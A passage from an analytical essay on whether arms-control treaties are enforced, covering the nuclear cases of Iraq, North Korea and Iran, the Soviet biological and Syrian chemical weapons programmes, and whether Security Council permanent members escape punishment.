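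Iraq is nonetheless a poor test of treaty enforcement. The coalition went to war over Kuwait, and the sanctions began eleven months before the Board made its finding. Inspectors could go anywhere and destroy what they found, backed by the threat of bombing. No state has accepted such terms in an ordinary treaty, and Iraq accepted them only because it had lost the war. Roberts thought the treaties still mattered, because without a global arms-control regime there would not have been the will to impose such harsh conditions.

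Iraq also had no dependable way to get the sanctions lifted. In 1997 the US Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that they should end once Iraq had met its weapons obligations. A government that expects to be punished whatever it does has little reason to comply. Iraq's cooperation worsened, and the inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes.

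### North Korea

North Korea had not lost a war, so other states had to find penalties that it could not refuse. It announced in March 1993 that it would leave the NPT, and the IAEA's Board found it in noncompliance on 1 April. In May the Security Council called on North Korea to reconsider but did not impose sanctions. In June 1994 the Board imposed one of the agency's own penalties, suspending all technical aid except medical projects. North Korea resigned from the IAEA three days later.

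The United States was by then seeking UN sanctions and had considered bombing Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear complex. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang, and in October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its plutonium plants under IAEA monitoring. In return, the United States and its partners promised fuel oil and two power reactors less suited to making bomb material. Roberts reports that Robert Gallucci, the American negotiator, credited sanctions with an instrumental role in North Korea's decisions. But the Security Council had not imposed any, so apart from a long-standing American embargo, the credit belongs to the threat of sanctions.

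The freeze lasted eight years. During that time the promised reactors fell far behind schedule, and North Korea secretly worked on enriching uranium. American officials confronted North Korea with the evidence in October 2002, and fuel deliveries stopped. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, and it left the treaty in January 2003.

Christopher Ford, who was the senior US State Department official for nonproliferation until 2021, writes in *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal* that China kept the Security Council from acting on the withdrawal until North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006. The first binding UN sanctions therefore came after that test, thirteen and a half years after the Board's finding. The Council tightened them until 2017, when they covered most of the country's exports and capped its oil imports. By then North Korea had carried out six nuclear tests.

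The sanctions did hurt North Korea. At a summit in Hanoi in 2019, Kim Jong Un offered to dismantle facilities at Yongbyon if the United States agreed to lift the main sanctions, but President Trump thought the offer was too small. Enforcement has weakened since then. Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) reports that Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel that tracked sanctions violations, and the panel's mandate ended on 30 April 2024. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own monitoring team that October. Some Council members seem to feel that the team lacks the authority of a UN body.

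The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that North Korea may have about 60 assembled warheads and material for at least 30 more, the German broadcaster DW reports. The IAEA has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009 and relies on satellite images and published photographs. It used these to identify a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon in 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says* (2026). North Korea calls its nuclear status irreversible.

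### Iran before 2025

In 2002 an exile group revealed that Iran was building a secret enrichment plant at Natanz. The next year the IAEA established that Iran had been working on enrichment for eighteen years and had concealed much of the work. The IAEA's Board put off a finding of noncompliance while Britain, France and Germany negotiated a pause in the work. Iran resumed part of the work in August 2005, and the Board found Iran in noncompliance that September. The Board reported the case to the Security Council in February 2006, and the first UN sanctions followed in December. The IAEA also withdrew some technical aid in 2007, but this made little difference because Iran was building its own centrifuges to enrich uranium.

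Iran expanded its nuclear programme as the sanctions grew, from a few hundred centrifuges in 2006 to about 19,000 by late 2013. But in 2012, American and European sanctions on its banks and oil trade cut its oil exports by about half. The next year Iranians elected a president, Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to get sanctions lifted. The United States also dropped its demand that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether.

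Under the agreement that followed in 2015, Iran removed two-thirds of its centrifuges, gave up 98% of its enriched uranium and accepted closer inspection. In return, other governments lifted most of the nuclear sanctions. Punitivists credit the loss of oil income, while managerialists credit the American concession. Managerialists can add that in 2005 the European governments rejected Iran's offer to begin with about 3,000 centrifuges, fewer than the agreement let it run.

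The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits in the 2015 nuclear agreement. The United States left the agreement anyway in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year and then began to exceed them. In 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60%, which is close to weapons grade.

### The attacks on Iran and the return of UN sanctions

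On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in noncompliance. Murphy's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) attributes the finding to Iran's failure to account for uranium traces at undeclared sites, which the agency had investigated for years. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. Neither government was carrying out a decision of the Board or the Security Council, but Iran accused both of using the inspectors' authority as cover, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

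The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three enrichment plants, which sanctions had never done. They also left the IAEA unable to monitor the programme. Inspectors had worked in Iran almost every day before June 2025, but Iran has kept them out of the bombed sites ever since. In November 2026 the agency still could not locate or verify 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. It could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. The agency has also said it has no credible evidence of a coordinated weapons programme, according to The Nation Thailand's *US clashes with China and Russia at UN over Iran nuclear issue* (2026).

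Diplomacy nearly restored some access. In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA signed an arrangement in Cairo on how inspections would resume. The agency's chronology shows that Iran cancelled it on 20 November, the day the Board adopted another resolution against Iran. The Iranian news site Tabnak (2026) published the text.

UN sanctions had meanwhile returned through snapback, an unusual procedure in the 2015 agreement. Any of the agreement's remaining members could complain of a serious breach, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. This meant that a permanent member could not use its veto to stop the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany triggered the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned that September.

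Russia and China dispute that snapback was legal. The committee that should oversee the sanctions has not met in the year since its revival, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council for first time in 20 years*. On 17 September 2026 the two countries vetoed an extension for its expert panel, although eleven of the Security Council's fifteen members voted in favour, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). Snapback removed the veto from the decision to restore sanctions, but permanent members can still obstruct the committee and experts who make sanctions work.

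The Board took fifteen months to report its 2025 finding to the Security Council. In a joint statement, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (UK Government, 2026), Britain, France, Germany and the United States said that the Board had deferred the report several times to give Iran a chance to cooperate, but that this had brought no improvement. On 9 September 2026 the Board voted to report Iran by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia and China were among those that voted against.

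By then the United States and Israel had attacked Iran again, starting a war on 28 February 2026. A ceasefire in April and a memorandum in June did not settle it. At the start of December, talks were still deadlocked and the US Navy was blockading Iranian ports, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026).

Iran, Russia and China say full inspections can resume only when attacks and threats of attack have ended, as Israel National News reported in *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026). The four Western governments reply that no state may suspend safeguards on its own. They are legally correct, because the safeguards agreement contains no exception for war. But inspectors would also reveal the location of Iran's remaining uranium to the world, including the governments that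 bombed the country. Iran has a military reason to keep the location secret whether or not it wants a bomb.

### Leaving the treaty under Article X

Iran could also follow North Korea out of the NPT. Article X lets a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party must give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice and describe the events, but nobody else has to agree with its judgement. A state's duty to accept NPT safeguards ends when it leaves, so it could acquire reactors, fuel and training as a member and then use them for weapons.

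North Korea did not give the full notice in 2003. It had suspended its 1993 withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect, and ten years later it argued that only that day of notice remained. The other parties have never settled whether the 2003 withdrawal was valid. Ford says officials at NPT conferences kept North Korea's nameplate behind the chair's desk, because either displaying it or throwing it away would have implied an answer.

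Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's safeguards department when North Korea left, accepted that states have a right to withdraw. He wanted the Security Council to fix the consequences beforehand, in a binding resolution that would apply to any state:

- The IAEA would get wider inspection powers in a state it had found in noncompliance.
- Safeguards on the state's sensitive fuel plants would continue after it left.
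- The state could not use material or facilities that had been under safeguards to make weapons.
- The Council would treat a notice of withdrawal as a threat to international peace. In a milder version, this would apply only to a state that the IAEA had already found in breach.

The last rule would settle in advance whether the Council may use its Chapter VII powers, but a permanent member could still veto the sanctions themselves.

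Acton focused on the violation that usually comes before a state withdraws from the treaty. He proposed that NPT members agree to treat safeguards noncompliance as a breach of Article III, and to assume that the most serious deliberate cases also breach Article II, the ban on making nuclear weapons. This would also make it harder for a state to leave while others were still arguing about whether it had broken the treaty.

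Ford doubted that the Council would ever adopt a general rule. He argued that Russia and China tolerate proliferation when it mainly threatens the United States and its allies. Many non-aligned states also regard the NPT's two classes of member as unfair and do not want to make leaving harder. He therefore proposed that willing governments act without the Council. They would pass laws that automatically sanction a state that leaves after a violation, agree within their alliances to treat such an exit as a threat to all, and write contracts that require a departing state to return nuclear equipment.

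Automatic sanctions are the most promising of these steps because they make punishment more certain, which matters a great deal in the deterrence condition. They would still have little effect on a country that hardly trades with the governments imposing them, as North Korea shows. The contracts look weaker because a supplier can't take back a reactor if the state refuses to hand it over.

There is also a respectable argument against prohibiting withdrawal completely. States ratified a treaty that let them leave, and Ford conceded that a country facing conquest might have good reason to do so. He cited a 1996 opinion in which the International Court of Justice concluded that it could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful if a state's survival were at stake. Ford overstated the opinion by reading it as holding that such use would be lawful.

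Ford thought no country had yet made a serious case for leaving the NPT. Iran's lawmakers now have a better one than he could have expected. Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* describes a bill introduced early in the 2026 war, whose supporters quoted Article X and pointed to the attacks on safeguarded nuclear sites. It is hard to deny that such attacks are extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject. But the Board had found Iran in noncompliance before the first attack, so even the milder version of Goldschmidt's rule would cover an Iranian exit.

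In late November 2026, the head of the Iranian parliament's security committee said that members were ready to pass a law withdrawing from the treaty as soon as the country's leaders decided on it, the Bulgarian site Vesti.bg (2026) reported. The treaty's other members are unlikely to close the gap before any Iranian withdrawal. Their 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, according to the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun (2026).

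### Late penalties or useful bargains

We can learn little about ordinary enforcement from Iraq, so the argument between punitivists and managerialists rests mostly on North Korea and Iran. Both countries faced a mix of pressure and reward that changed over time.

| Period | Pressure | What other states offered | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1994–2002 | Threat of UN sanctions at the start | Fuel oil and two reactors | Plutonium freeze, but secret work on enrichment |
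| North Korea, 2003–05 | No UN sanctions | Aid and security assurances, in talks among six countries | More plutonium for weapons |
| North Korea, 2006–17 | Growing UN sanctions | Aid, in occasional talks | Six nuclear tests, despite a temporary shutdown at Yongbyon |
| Iran, 2006–12 | Growing sanctions | Trade and nuclear help if it stopped enriching | Thousands more centrifuges |
| Iran, 2013–18 | Severe sanctions, then relief | Sanctions relief and limited enrichment | Large cuts in centrifuges and uranium |
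| Iran, 2018 to June 2025 | Severe American sanctions | Talks on a new deal, without success | A year within the limits, then enrichment to 60% |
| Iran, since June 2025 | Air strikes, war and UN sanctions | Talks, without success | Damaged plants, missing uranium and few inspections |

Supporters of punishment can fairly argue that the penalties came too late. The first UN sanctions on North Korea came thirteen years after the Board's finding, and North Korea could see that China would protect it. Iran faced its first UN sanctions four years after Natanz was exposed, and measures that seriously damaged its economy took another six. Penalties this slow and uncertain were unlikely to deter a government that badly wanted a nuclear option.

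Harsher punishment did not reliably improve conduct, however. The American sanctions of 2018 were harsh and came quickly, and Iran responded by enriching more. Iran was keeping the agreement at the time, so a punitivist can fairly answer that the sanctions gave it no reason to believe compliance would be rewarded. The strikes of 2025 are harder to judge. They set back Iran's ability to enrich, but a penalty is meant to restore compliance, and Iran now complies less than it did before them.

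The managerialists' best evidence is that the two longest periods of restraint both came from negotiated bargains, one with North Korea and one with Iran. But neither state had misread the treaty or lacked the means to keep it, which are the causes of noncompliance that Chayes and Chayes described. Both had deceived inspectors for years, and other states then rewarded them for stopping, which creates the moral hazard that Downs described. Both bargains also followed serious pressure, and North Korea cheated on its bargain while receiving fuel oil under it.

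In both bargains, pressure came with an offer the government could accept. Iran faced heavy sanctions in both 2012 and 2013, but the United States agreed only in 2013 that Iran might keep some enrichment. These are only two cases, and Iran had also just elected a new president, so it might have moved towards a deal on easier terms. Still, the pattern fits both countries better than either model alone.

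A threat also has to include a believable promise that compliance will end the punishment. Albright's statement undercut that promise for Iraq, and the American withdrawal of 2018 undercut it for Iran. Libya gave up a secret centrifuge programme in 2003 after years of sanctions and months of private talks, and other states restored normal relations. Eight years later, NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. NATO was responding to his attacks on Libyan civilians, but North Korea's foreign ministry said that disarmament had left Libya open to invasion. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, now calls sanctions "a cost to pay for our sovereignty", according to Infokava's *Iran in Doha* (2026). A government that sees sanctions this way will not give up much to have them lifted.

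### States that never started

Iraq, North Korea and Iran became enforcement cases because nothing had deterred them from starting weapons programmes. As Downs pointed out, when deterrence works there is no violation to punish. Its successes here would be governments that considered a weapons programme and decided against it.

In the late 1970s, American law began to require sanctions against states that sought nuclear weapons technology. In a 2014 article, "The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions", the political scientist Nicholas Miller argued that the threat then deterred countries that depended on the United States for trade or protection. On his account, only governments with little to lose from American sanctions still started weapons programmes, so sanctions failed against them. If he is right, sanctions have a low success rate in the cases where they were imposed partly because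 the threat of them deterred other countries from starting programmes.

This is the strongest evidence on the punitivist side, but it concerns a threat by one powerful state rather than a penalty in a treaty. It also has other possible explanations. Countries that depend on the United States often have its military protection, so they have less need for nuclear weapons. Over the same years, more states joined the NPT and suppliers tightened their export controls.

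Separating these explanations would require comparing governments that faced similar military threats and had similar technical skills, but differed in how much American sanctions could hurt them. Records of leaders' private discussions would help even more. If they showed that officials who shelved a weapons programme had worried about losing trade or aid, that would be evidence that the threat of punishment worked, though it would deserve less credit if those officials had mostly decided they did not need a bomb. Such records exist for South Korea and Taiwan, where American pressure clearly mattered, but those governments relied on the United States for their survival. The records for North Korea and Iran are closed.

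## Whether permanent members of the Security Council and their allies escape punishment

North Korea and Iran were both penalized for defying inspectors, even if the penalties came late. Hughes found that the Security Council's permanent members and their allies are hardly punished at all, and called them "fundamentally impervious to punitive measures". If he is right, a treaty that binds the states with the largest arsenals has to rely on something other than punishment.

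### How Hughes reached his conclusion

Hughes collected incidents of noncompliance with the biological, chemical and nuclear treaties and compared the response each treaty prescribes with what other states did. He identified the scale of the violation and the identity of the violator as possible explanations for the pattern.

He found that states did take the steps the treaties prescribe for large violations. But under all three treaties those steps end at the Security Council, where a permanent member can protect itself or an ally. Iraq had no protector in 1991 and suffered the full range of penalties. The Soviet Union did not face the full range for its biological weapons programme, nor did Syria for its chemical attacks.

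This method compares only a few cases, so it can't show how often protection works. Iraq is also hard to compare with the other two because it had just lost a war.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). Britain's draft included on-site verification, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed it from the final text, according to CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland. The Soviet government was then starting a huge expansion of its own programme, by far the largest that any country has run, according to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and production plants under civilian cover worked on the weapons, as Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* describes. Many of the institutes and plants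 belonged to Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation created in 1973.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg) and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States raised its suspicions with Moscow the next year, but other governments organised no joint response. *WMD Compliance and Enforcement in a Changing Global Context* (Wunderlich, Müller and Jakob, 2021) reports that Sweden tried to add a verification system to the Biological Weapons Convention but won too little support. The parties settled for clearer rules on consultation.

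Nobody took the case to the Security Council under Article VI. A complaint under that article was supposed to include all possible evidence, which could have exposed intelligence sources, and the Soviet Union could have vetoed an investigation anyway. The evidence was also in dispute. Some Western scientists thought the meat story plausible, and a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson did not show until 1994 that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the plant.

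Governments learned much more in late 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, a research director at Biopreparat, defected to Britain. The American and British leaders confronted Mikhail Gorbachev, who agreed to let their experts visit Biopreparat sites. Kelly (2002), a British microbiologist who took part in all the visits, describes them in *Verification Yearbook 2002*. At four institutes in January 1991, the hosts used quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of some rooms. Technicians at one institute admitted to smallpox research, and senior officials then contradicted them. At another, the hosts said their milling machines were for grinding salt.

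Boris Yeltsin was the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak. As Russia's president in 1992, he admitted that military work had caused it and that the Soviet Union had broken the convention. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to allow visits to any non-military biological site at any time. Teams visited four Russian sites in 1993 and 1994 and found signs of a weapons programme at three, such as large-scale production equipment in hardened buildings and space for weapons-filling lines.

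Russia insisted on equal treatment, so its experts inspected American and British sites too. Two of the sites belonged to the drug company Pfizer, which admitted the experts only after Vice President Al Gore intervened. Kelly thought that the drug industry's anger over these visits contributed to the American rejection of the BWC verification protocol in 2001. The three governments argued over how long a visit could last and where a site ended. Russia never opened its military laboratories. The process ended in April 1996 with a letter from the Russian foreign minister that the US Secretary of State did not answer.

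No authorised body ever found the Soviet Union or Russia in violation. The convention sets no penalty, and no state invoked Article V or VI. Other countries imposed only slight penalties, and the United States helped pay for civilian work for former Soviet weapons scientists, mainly to keep them from selling their skills abroad. Russia's conduct changed only in part, and Kelly attributed the conversion of some sites to the country's economic decline. The military side of the programme is still poorly understood. CSWMD, a research centre at the US National Defense University, points out that the available accounts come from Biopreparat staff, who were not cleared to know about high-level decisions. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* records that Russia denies having any illegal programme, but the US State Department has said since 2021 that Russia has one.

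The veto explains only some of this leniency. Kelly expected Russia to veto any Article VI investigation, but the British and American governments never tested this. They had other business with Russia in the 1990s that looked more likely to succeed, and they dropped the matter.

In 2022, Russia became the first state to use Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention when it accused the United States of running a military biological programme in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal was seven votes short of the nine it needed, so it would have failed even without the vetoes.

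### Syria's chemical weapons and Russian protection

After the sarin attack on Ghouta killed hundreds of people in August 2013, the United States threatened air strikes. Russia persuaded its ally Syria to join the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) and give up its chemical weapons instead. The Security Council endorsed the plan unanimously and said it would impose measures under Chapter VII if Syria did not comply. By 2016 international teams had overseen the destruction or conversion of everything Syria had declared.

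Punitivists can claim this as a success, since a threat of force partly disarmed a permanent member's ally. But Syria had kept some of its weapons, and chemical attacks resumed in 2014. In 2015 Russia agreed to a joint team from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to identify the attackers. After the team blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, Russia and China vetoed sanctions on Syria in February 2017, despite the Council's earlier promise. That April a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people, and Russia vetoed a resolution condemning it. Russia then vetoed extensions of the team's work three times in October and November, and the team shut down.

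No member of the OPCW has a veto, and in June 2018 the members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation itself assign blame for chemical attacks. Its new investigators reported in April 2020 that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks in March 2017. The members then began to apply the escalating measures in Article XII. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and resolve the matter. Syria did not, and in April 2021 the Conference voted 87 to 15 to suspend its right to vote in either body, stand for election to the Council or hold office. In 2023 the Conference also recommended the trade restrictions.

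Western governments also punished Syria outside the treaty, with their own sanctions and with military strikes. The United States fired cruise missiles at a Syrian air base after the attack on Khan Shaykhun, and struck again with Britain and France in April 2018 after an attack on the town of Douma. Wunderlich and colleagues object that both sets of strikes came before OPCW investigators had confirmed the attacks, which did little to strengthen the organisation's authority.

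The main wave of chemical attacks ended in 2018, three years before the suspension, so the treaty's penalty can't have ended it. The 2018 strikes may have helped, although the 2017 strike had not prevented the Douma attack. By mid-2018 the government had also retaken most of the rebel areas near Damascus and had less use for chemical weapons. Neither the strikes nor the suspension got Syria to correct its declaration.

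Rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and Russia gave him asylum. The head of the OPCW visited Damascus two months later. The new government has promised to eliminate the rest of the chemical programme. This is the largest change in Syria's chemical weapons policy since 2013, and it resulted from a change of government that no treaty body brought about.

Syria's nuclear case fits Hughes's claim better. In 2007 Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) later judged was very likely a reactor. Wunderlich and colleagues recount that Syria razed the site and refused inspectors the access they wanted. The IAEA's Board of Governors, where no state has a veto, found Syria in noncompliance in 2011 and reported it to the Security Council. Russia and China opposed serious measures, and the Council took none.

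### Russia and the Chemical Weapons Convention

Russia has itself been accused of using chemical weapons. In March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter were poisoned in the English city of Salisbury with a novichok, a type of nerve agent developed by Soviet scientists. Three other people fell ill, and one of them, Dawn Sturgess, died that July. Russia denied involvement. A British public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Vladimir Putin must have authorised the attack.

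More than 20 countries responded to the Salisbury poisoning by expelling about 150 Russian diplomats. The United States imposed sanctions under a 1991 law on chemical and biological weapons, and the European Union created a new sanctions programme for chemical attacks. These penalties evidently did not deter a second poisoning. In August 2020 another novichok nearly killed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in Russia, and Western governments added more sanctions.

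OPCW experts helped identify the poison in both cases, but the members made no finding against Russia. In 2019 the members, including Russia, agreed unanimously to add several novichoks to the treaty's list of most tightly controlled chemicals. In October 2021, 45 members used the Article IX consultation procedure to put formal questions to Russia about Navalny, and Russia answered with questions of its own. No member asked for a challenge inspection, although Russia could not have vetoed one.

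Russia has been accused of much wider use of chemical weapons in the war in Ukraine. The CWC lets police use tear gas but bans it as a method of warfare. In May 2024 the United States said that Russian forces had used tear gas in warfare, along with chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. OPCW experts who visited Ukraine in 2024 and 2025 confirmed that samples from the front line contained CS, a common tear gas, but they had no mandate to say who had used it. Dutch and German intelligence services reported in July 2025 that Russian use of chemicals was increasing. Russia denies the charge and accuses Ukraine of the same.

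Britain and other governments responded with sanctions on Russian military units and officers. These probably added little, because Russia was already under some of the world's heaviest sanctions for the invasion itself. In the deterrence condition, L is small for a state that has already lost most of its Western trade.

Russia did lose influence inside the OPCW, and it could not veto the loss. It had sat on the Executive Council since the organisation began, but it failed to win re-election in November 2023 and lost again a year later. It therefore had no seat or vote on the Council for all of 2025 and at least the first months of 2026. But Russia lost the seat in an ordinary election, with no finding of a violation, and it kept its membership and its vote in the Conference.

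### The nuclear powers' promise to disarm

Many non-nuclear states say that all five permanent members have neglected their duty under Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

The NPT's disarmament duty was weakly worded from the start. Mian (2003) recounts in *The American Problem* that the American and Soviet drafts mentioned disarmament only in the preamble, and that Mexico proposed making it an article. The superpowers then accepted a duty to negotiate but not to reach an agreement. In 1996 the International Court of Justice said unanimously that states must also bring the negotiations to a conclusion, but its opinion was advisory and bound nobody. At the NPT's 2000 review conference, the five permanent members gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals and agreed with the other parties on thirteen steps. One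 step was to preserve the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the United States left in 2002. Another was to bring the nuclear test ban treaty into force, which has still not happened.

The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty can partly defend their record on disarmament by pointing to the fall in the world's nuclear warheads, from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 today. Nearly all of the cuts were American and Russian. But they owe more to the end of the Cold War than to Article VI of the treaty, and China is now expanding its arsenal. Whether the five are in breach of Article VI depends on what its duty to negotiate in "good faith" requires, and no treaty body has the authority to decide.

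The neglect has done some diplomatic harm. Wunderlich and colleagues report that leading non-aligned states have blocked stronger nuclear verification and enforcement, citing the lack of progress on disarmament. Frustration also led many non-nuclear states to draw up the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which none of the nuclear powers has joined. The Carnegie Endowment (2005), an American think tank, warned that governments might refuse to follow Washington if it ignored their priorities, even if they agreed with it about nuclear dangers. This harm is mostly to the treaty system as a whole, so it gives a nuclear power little reason to change course.

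### Mian's argument about the United States

Mian, a physicist at Princeton University, argued that a treaty enforcement system should be judged by how well it works against the most powerful state. He borrowed a story in which a captured pirate tells Alexander the Great that they differ only in the size of their fleets. In Mian's view, the United States bases its response to a nuclear programme much more on its own interests in the country and region than on the gravity of the violation. He called this "an American standard" rather than a double standard.

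After Israel bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981, the IAEA's General Conference, where every member has a vote, suspended technical aid to Israel. The next year it voted to bar Israel from taking part in the meeting. The American delegation walked out and announced that the United States, the agency's largest contributor, would reconsider its support. A few months later the IAEA declared that Israel remained a full member, and the United States returned.

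He also pointed to the conditions that the United States attached when it ratified the CWC, which include a right to refuse inspections. John Gee, then the OPCW's deputy head, said the conditions appeared contrary to the convention. The other members have not penalised the United States for these conditions or for missing its destruction deadline.

Iraq lost American protection when it invaded Kuwait, a friend of the United States. During Iraq's war with Iran in the 1980s, the United States gave it military intelligence while Iraqi forces were using chemical weapons. After the invasion of Kuwait, Iraq's weapons programmes became grounds for disarmament and sanctions. American interests had changed, though Iraq had been just as guilty in 1988 as it was in 1991.

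Some of Mian's comparisons are weaker. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the NPT, so their nuclear weapons do not violate it. The United States also acted lawfully when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed withdrawal with six months' notice. Mian deliberately judged states against wider expectations of justice as well as treaty obligations, so his argument is stronger as a criticism of the system's fairness than as evidence about how states respond to breaches.

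### Where the claim holds and where it fails

| Case | Formal finding | Treaty penalty | Outside costs | Change in conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | None | None exists; Articles V and VI unused | Diplomatic pressure | Partial, as the Soviet Union collapsed |
| Syrian chemical weapons | Yes, by OPCW members | Rights suspended; trade limits recommended | Air strikes and sanctions | Main wave of attacks ended in 2018; new policy after Assad fell |
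| Novichok poisonings | None | None | Expulsions and sanctions | A second poisoning two years later |
| Chemicals in Ukraine | None | None | Sanctions; possibly the lost Council seat | Reports of use continued in 2025 |
| NPT Article VI | None | None exists | Diplomatic friction | Deep cuts, mostly for other reasons |

"Impervious" could mean that nobody punishes these states, or that punishment has no effect on them. Only the narrower claim that the Security Council has not punished them holds in every row of the table. Syria received the treaty's own penalty, and both Syria and Russia faced consequences outside the treaty that most governments would want to avoid. Cases in which punishment changed what they did are harder to find, though the 2018 strikes on Syria may be one.

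The evidence also comes from very few states. The clearest deliberate violations by a permanent member are all Soviet or Russian. Britain and France have no comparable case, and the only charge against China is the shared one under Article VI. Any conclusion about permanent members therefore rests largely on Soviet and Russian cases, with some support from the mild treatment of the United States.

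The claim that allies escape punishment is weaker than the claim that permanent members do, because a member protects an ally from the Council only while it thinks doing so is worth the trouble. China has had a defence treaty with North Korea since 1961. It delayed and softened UN sanctions on North Korea but voted for every round from 2006 to 2017. The United States forced its allies South Korea and Taiwan to give up nuclear work in the 1970s.

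### The veto or the power behind it

Without the veto, the Security Council would probably have imposed sanctions on Syria in 2017 and kept the joint investigation going. But the veto is only part of the reason permanent members escape punishment. No country has a veto in the OPCW, whose Conference can suspend a member's rights by a two-thirds majority. It did so with Syria but has never held such a vote on Russia. According to Wunderlich and colleagues, using the treaty's procedures may split the members and weaken the organisation, while leaving them unused suggests that violators can escape. The risk of using them is much greater with a major power, which can retaliate, withdraw its money or leave.

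Israel's return to the IAEA supports the same explanation, since the United States had no veto there and secured that return by threatening to leave. North Korea, which also has no veto, has avoided military attack partly because it could do terrible damage to South Korea in return.

The Suez crisis of 1956 had nothing to do with arms control, but it separates the effect of the veto from the effect of power. Britain and France attacked Egypt and vetoed the Security Council's calls for a ceasefire. The United States then refused to support the falling pound, and Britain soon agreed to withdraw. Britain's veto had blocked the Council but could not protect it from a stronger state on which it depended.

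The veto lets permanent members shield themselves and their allies from Security Council sanctions, the only penalties that every UN member must apply. A state's power also protects it, because other governments are reluctant to penalize a powerful state and it can survive the penalties they do impose. Abolishing the veto would leave that second protection intact, so it would help much more against a state like Assad's Syria than against Russia, China or the United States.

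### What would refute the claim

A clear counterexample would be a permanent member that deliberately broke an arms treaty, suffered a serious penalty over its objections, and returned to compliance because of it. The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk comes closest. In *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018) studied four long-running violations and found that states resolved only this one peacefully. But the pressure came from a rival superpower in a two-party treaty, with no international body involved. They add that the Soviet Union might have held out if Gorbachev had not come to power.

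The OPCW could provide a direct test by asking its investigators who used chemicals in Ukraine and, if they blamed Russia, voting on whether to suspend its rights under the treaty. Suspension would show that a treaty body can punish a permanent member. It would refute Hughes's claim in the stronger sense only if Russian forces then stopped using the chemicals while the war was still going on. If the fighting had already ended, nobody could tell whether they stopped because of the penalty or because the war was over.

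## Whether rival great powers can hold each other to a treaty by reciprocity

A permanent member with nothing to fear from the Security Council may still want to keep a treaty's benefits. Thomas Schelling, an American economist who helped found the theory of arms control, distinguished three ways of enforcing an agreement. The first resembles criminal law, in that the injured party punishes a violation as a wrong. The second resembles civil law, in that the violator must compensate the injured party for any harm that party can prove. The third and mildest is release, in which the violator owes nothing but the other party no longer has to keep its side of the agreement. Schelling noted that most international agreements allow for release.

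Rival great powers have little besides reciprocity to hold each other to a treaty, since neither will let a court fine it. The basic form of reciprocity is release, in which a state answers a violation by withdrawing its own compliance in equal or greater measure.

Four disputes between major powers help test whether reciprocity can hold them to a treaty. None of the treaties gave an independent body the power to find a violation, and none set a penalty. Of the four questions, the cases therefore differ only on what the other side did and whether the disputed conduct changed.

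### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against missiles. A country could make interceptors and launchers in secret and deploy them fairly quickly. But the large radars that a national defence needed took five to seven years to build, as Koch and colleagues explain, and nobody could hide them from satellites. Restricting the radars therefore gave each side years of warning if the other started to build a national defence.

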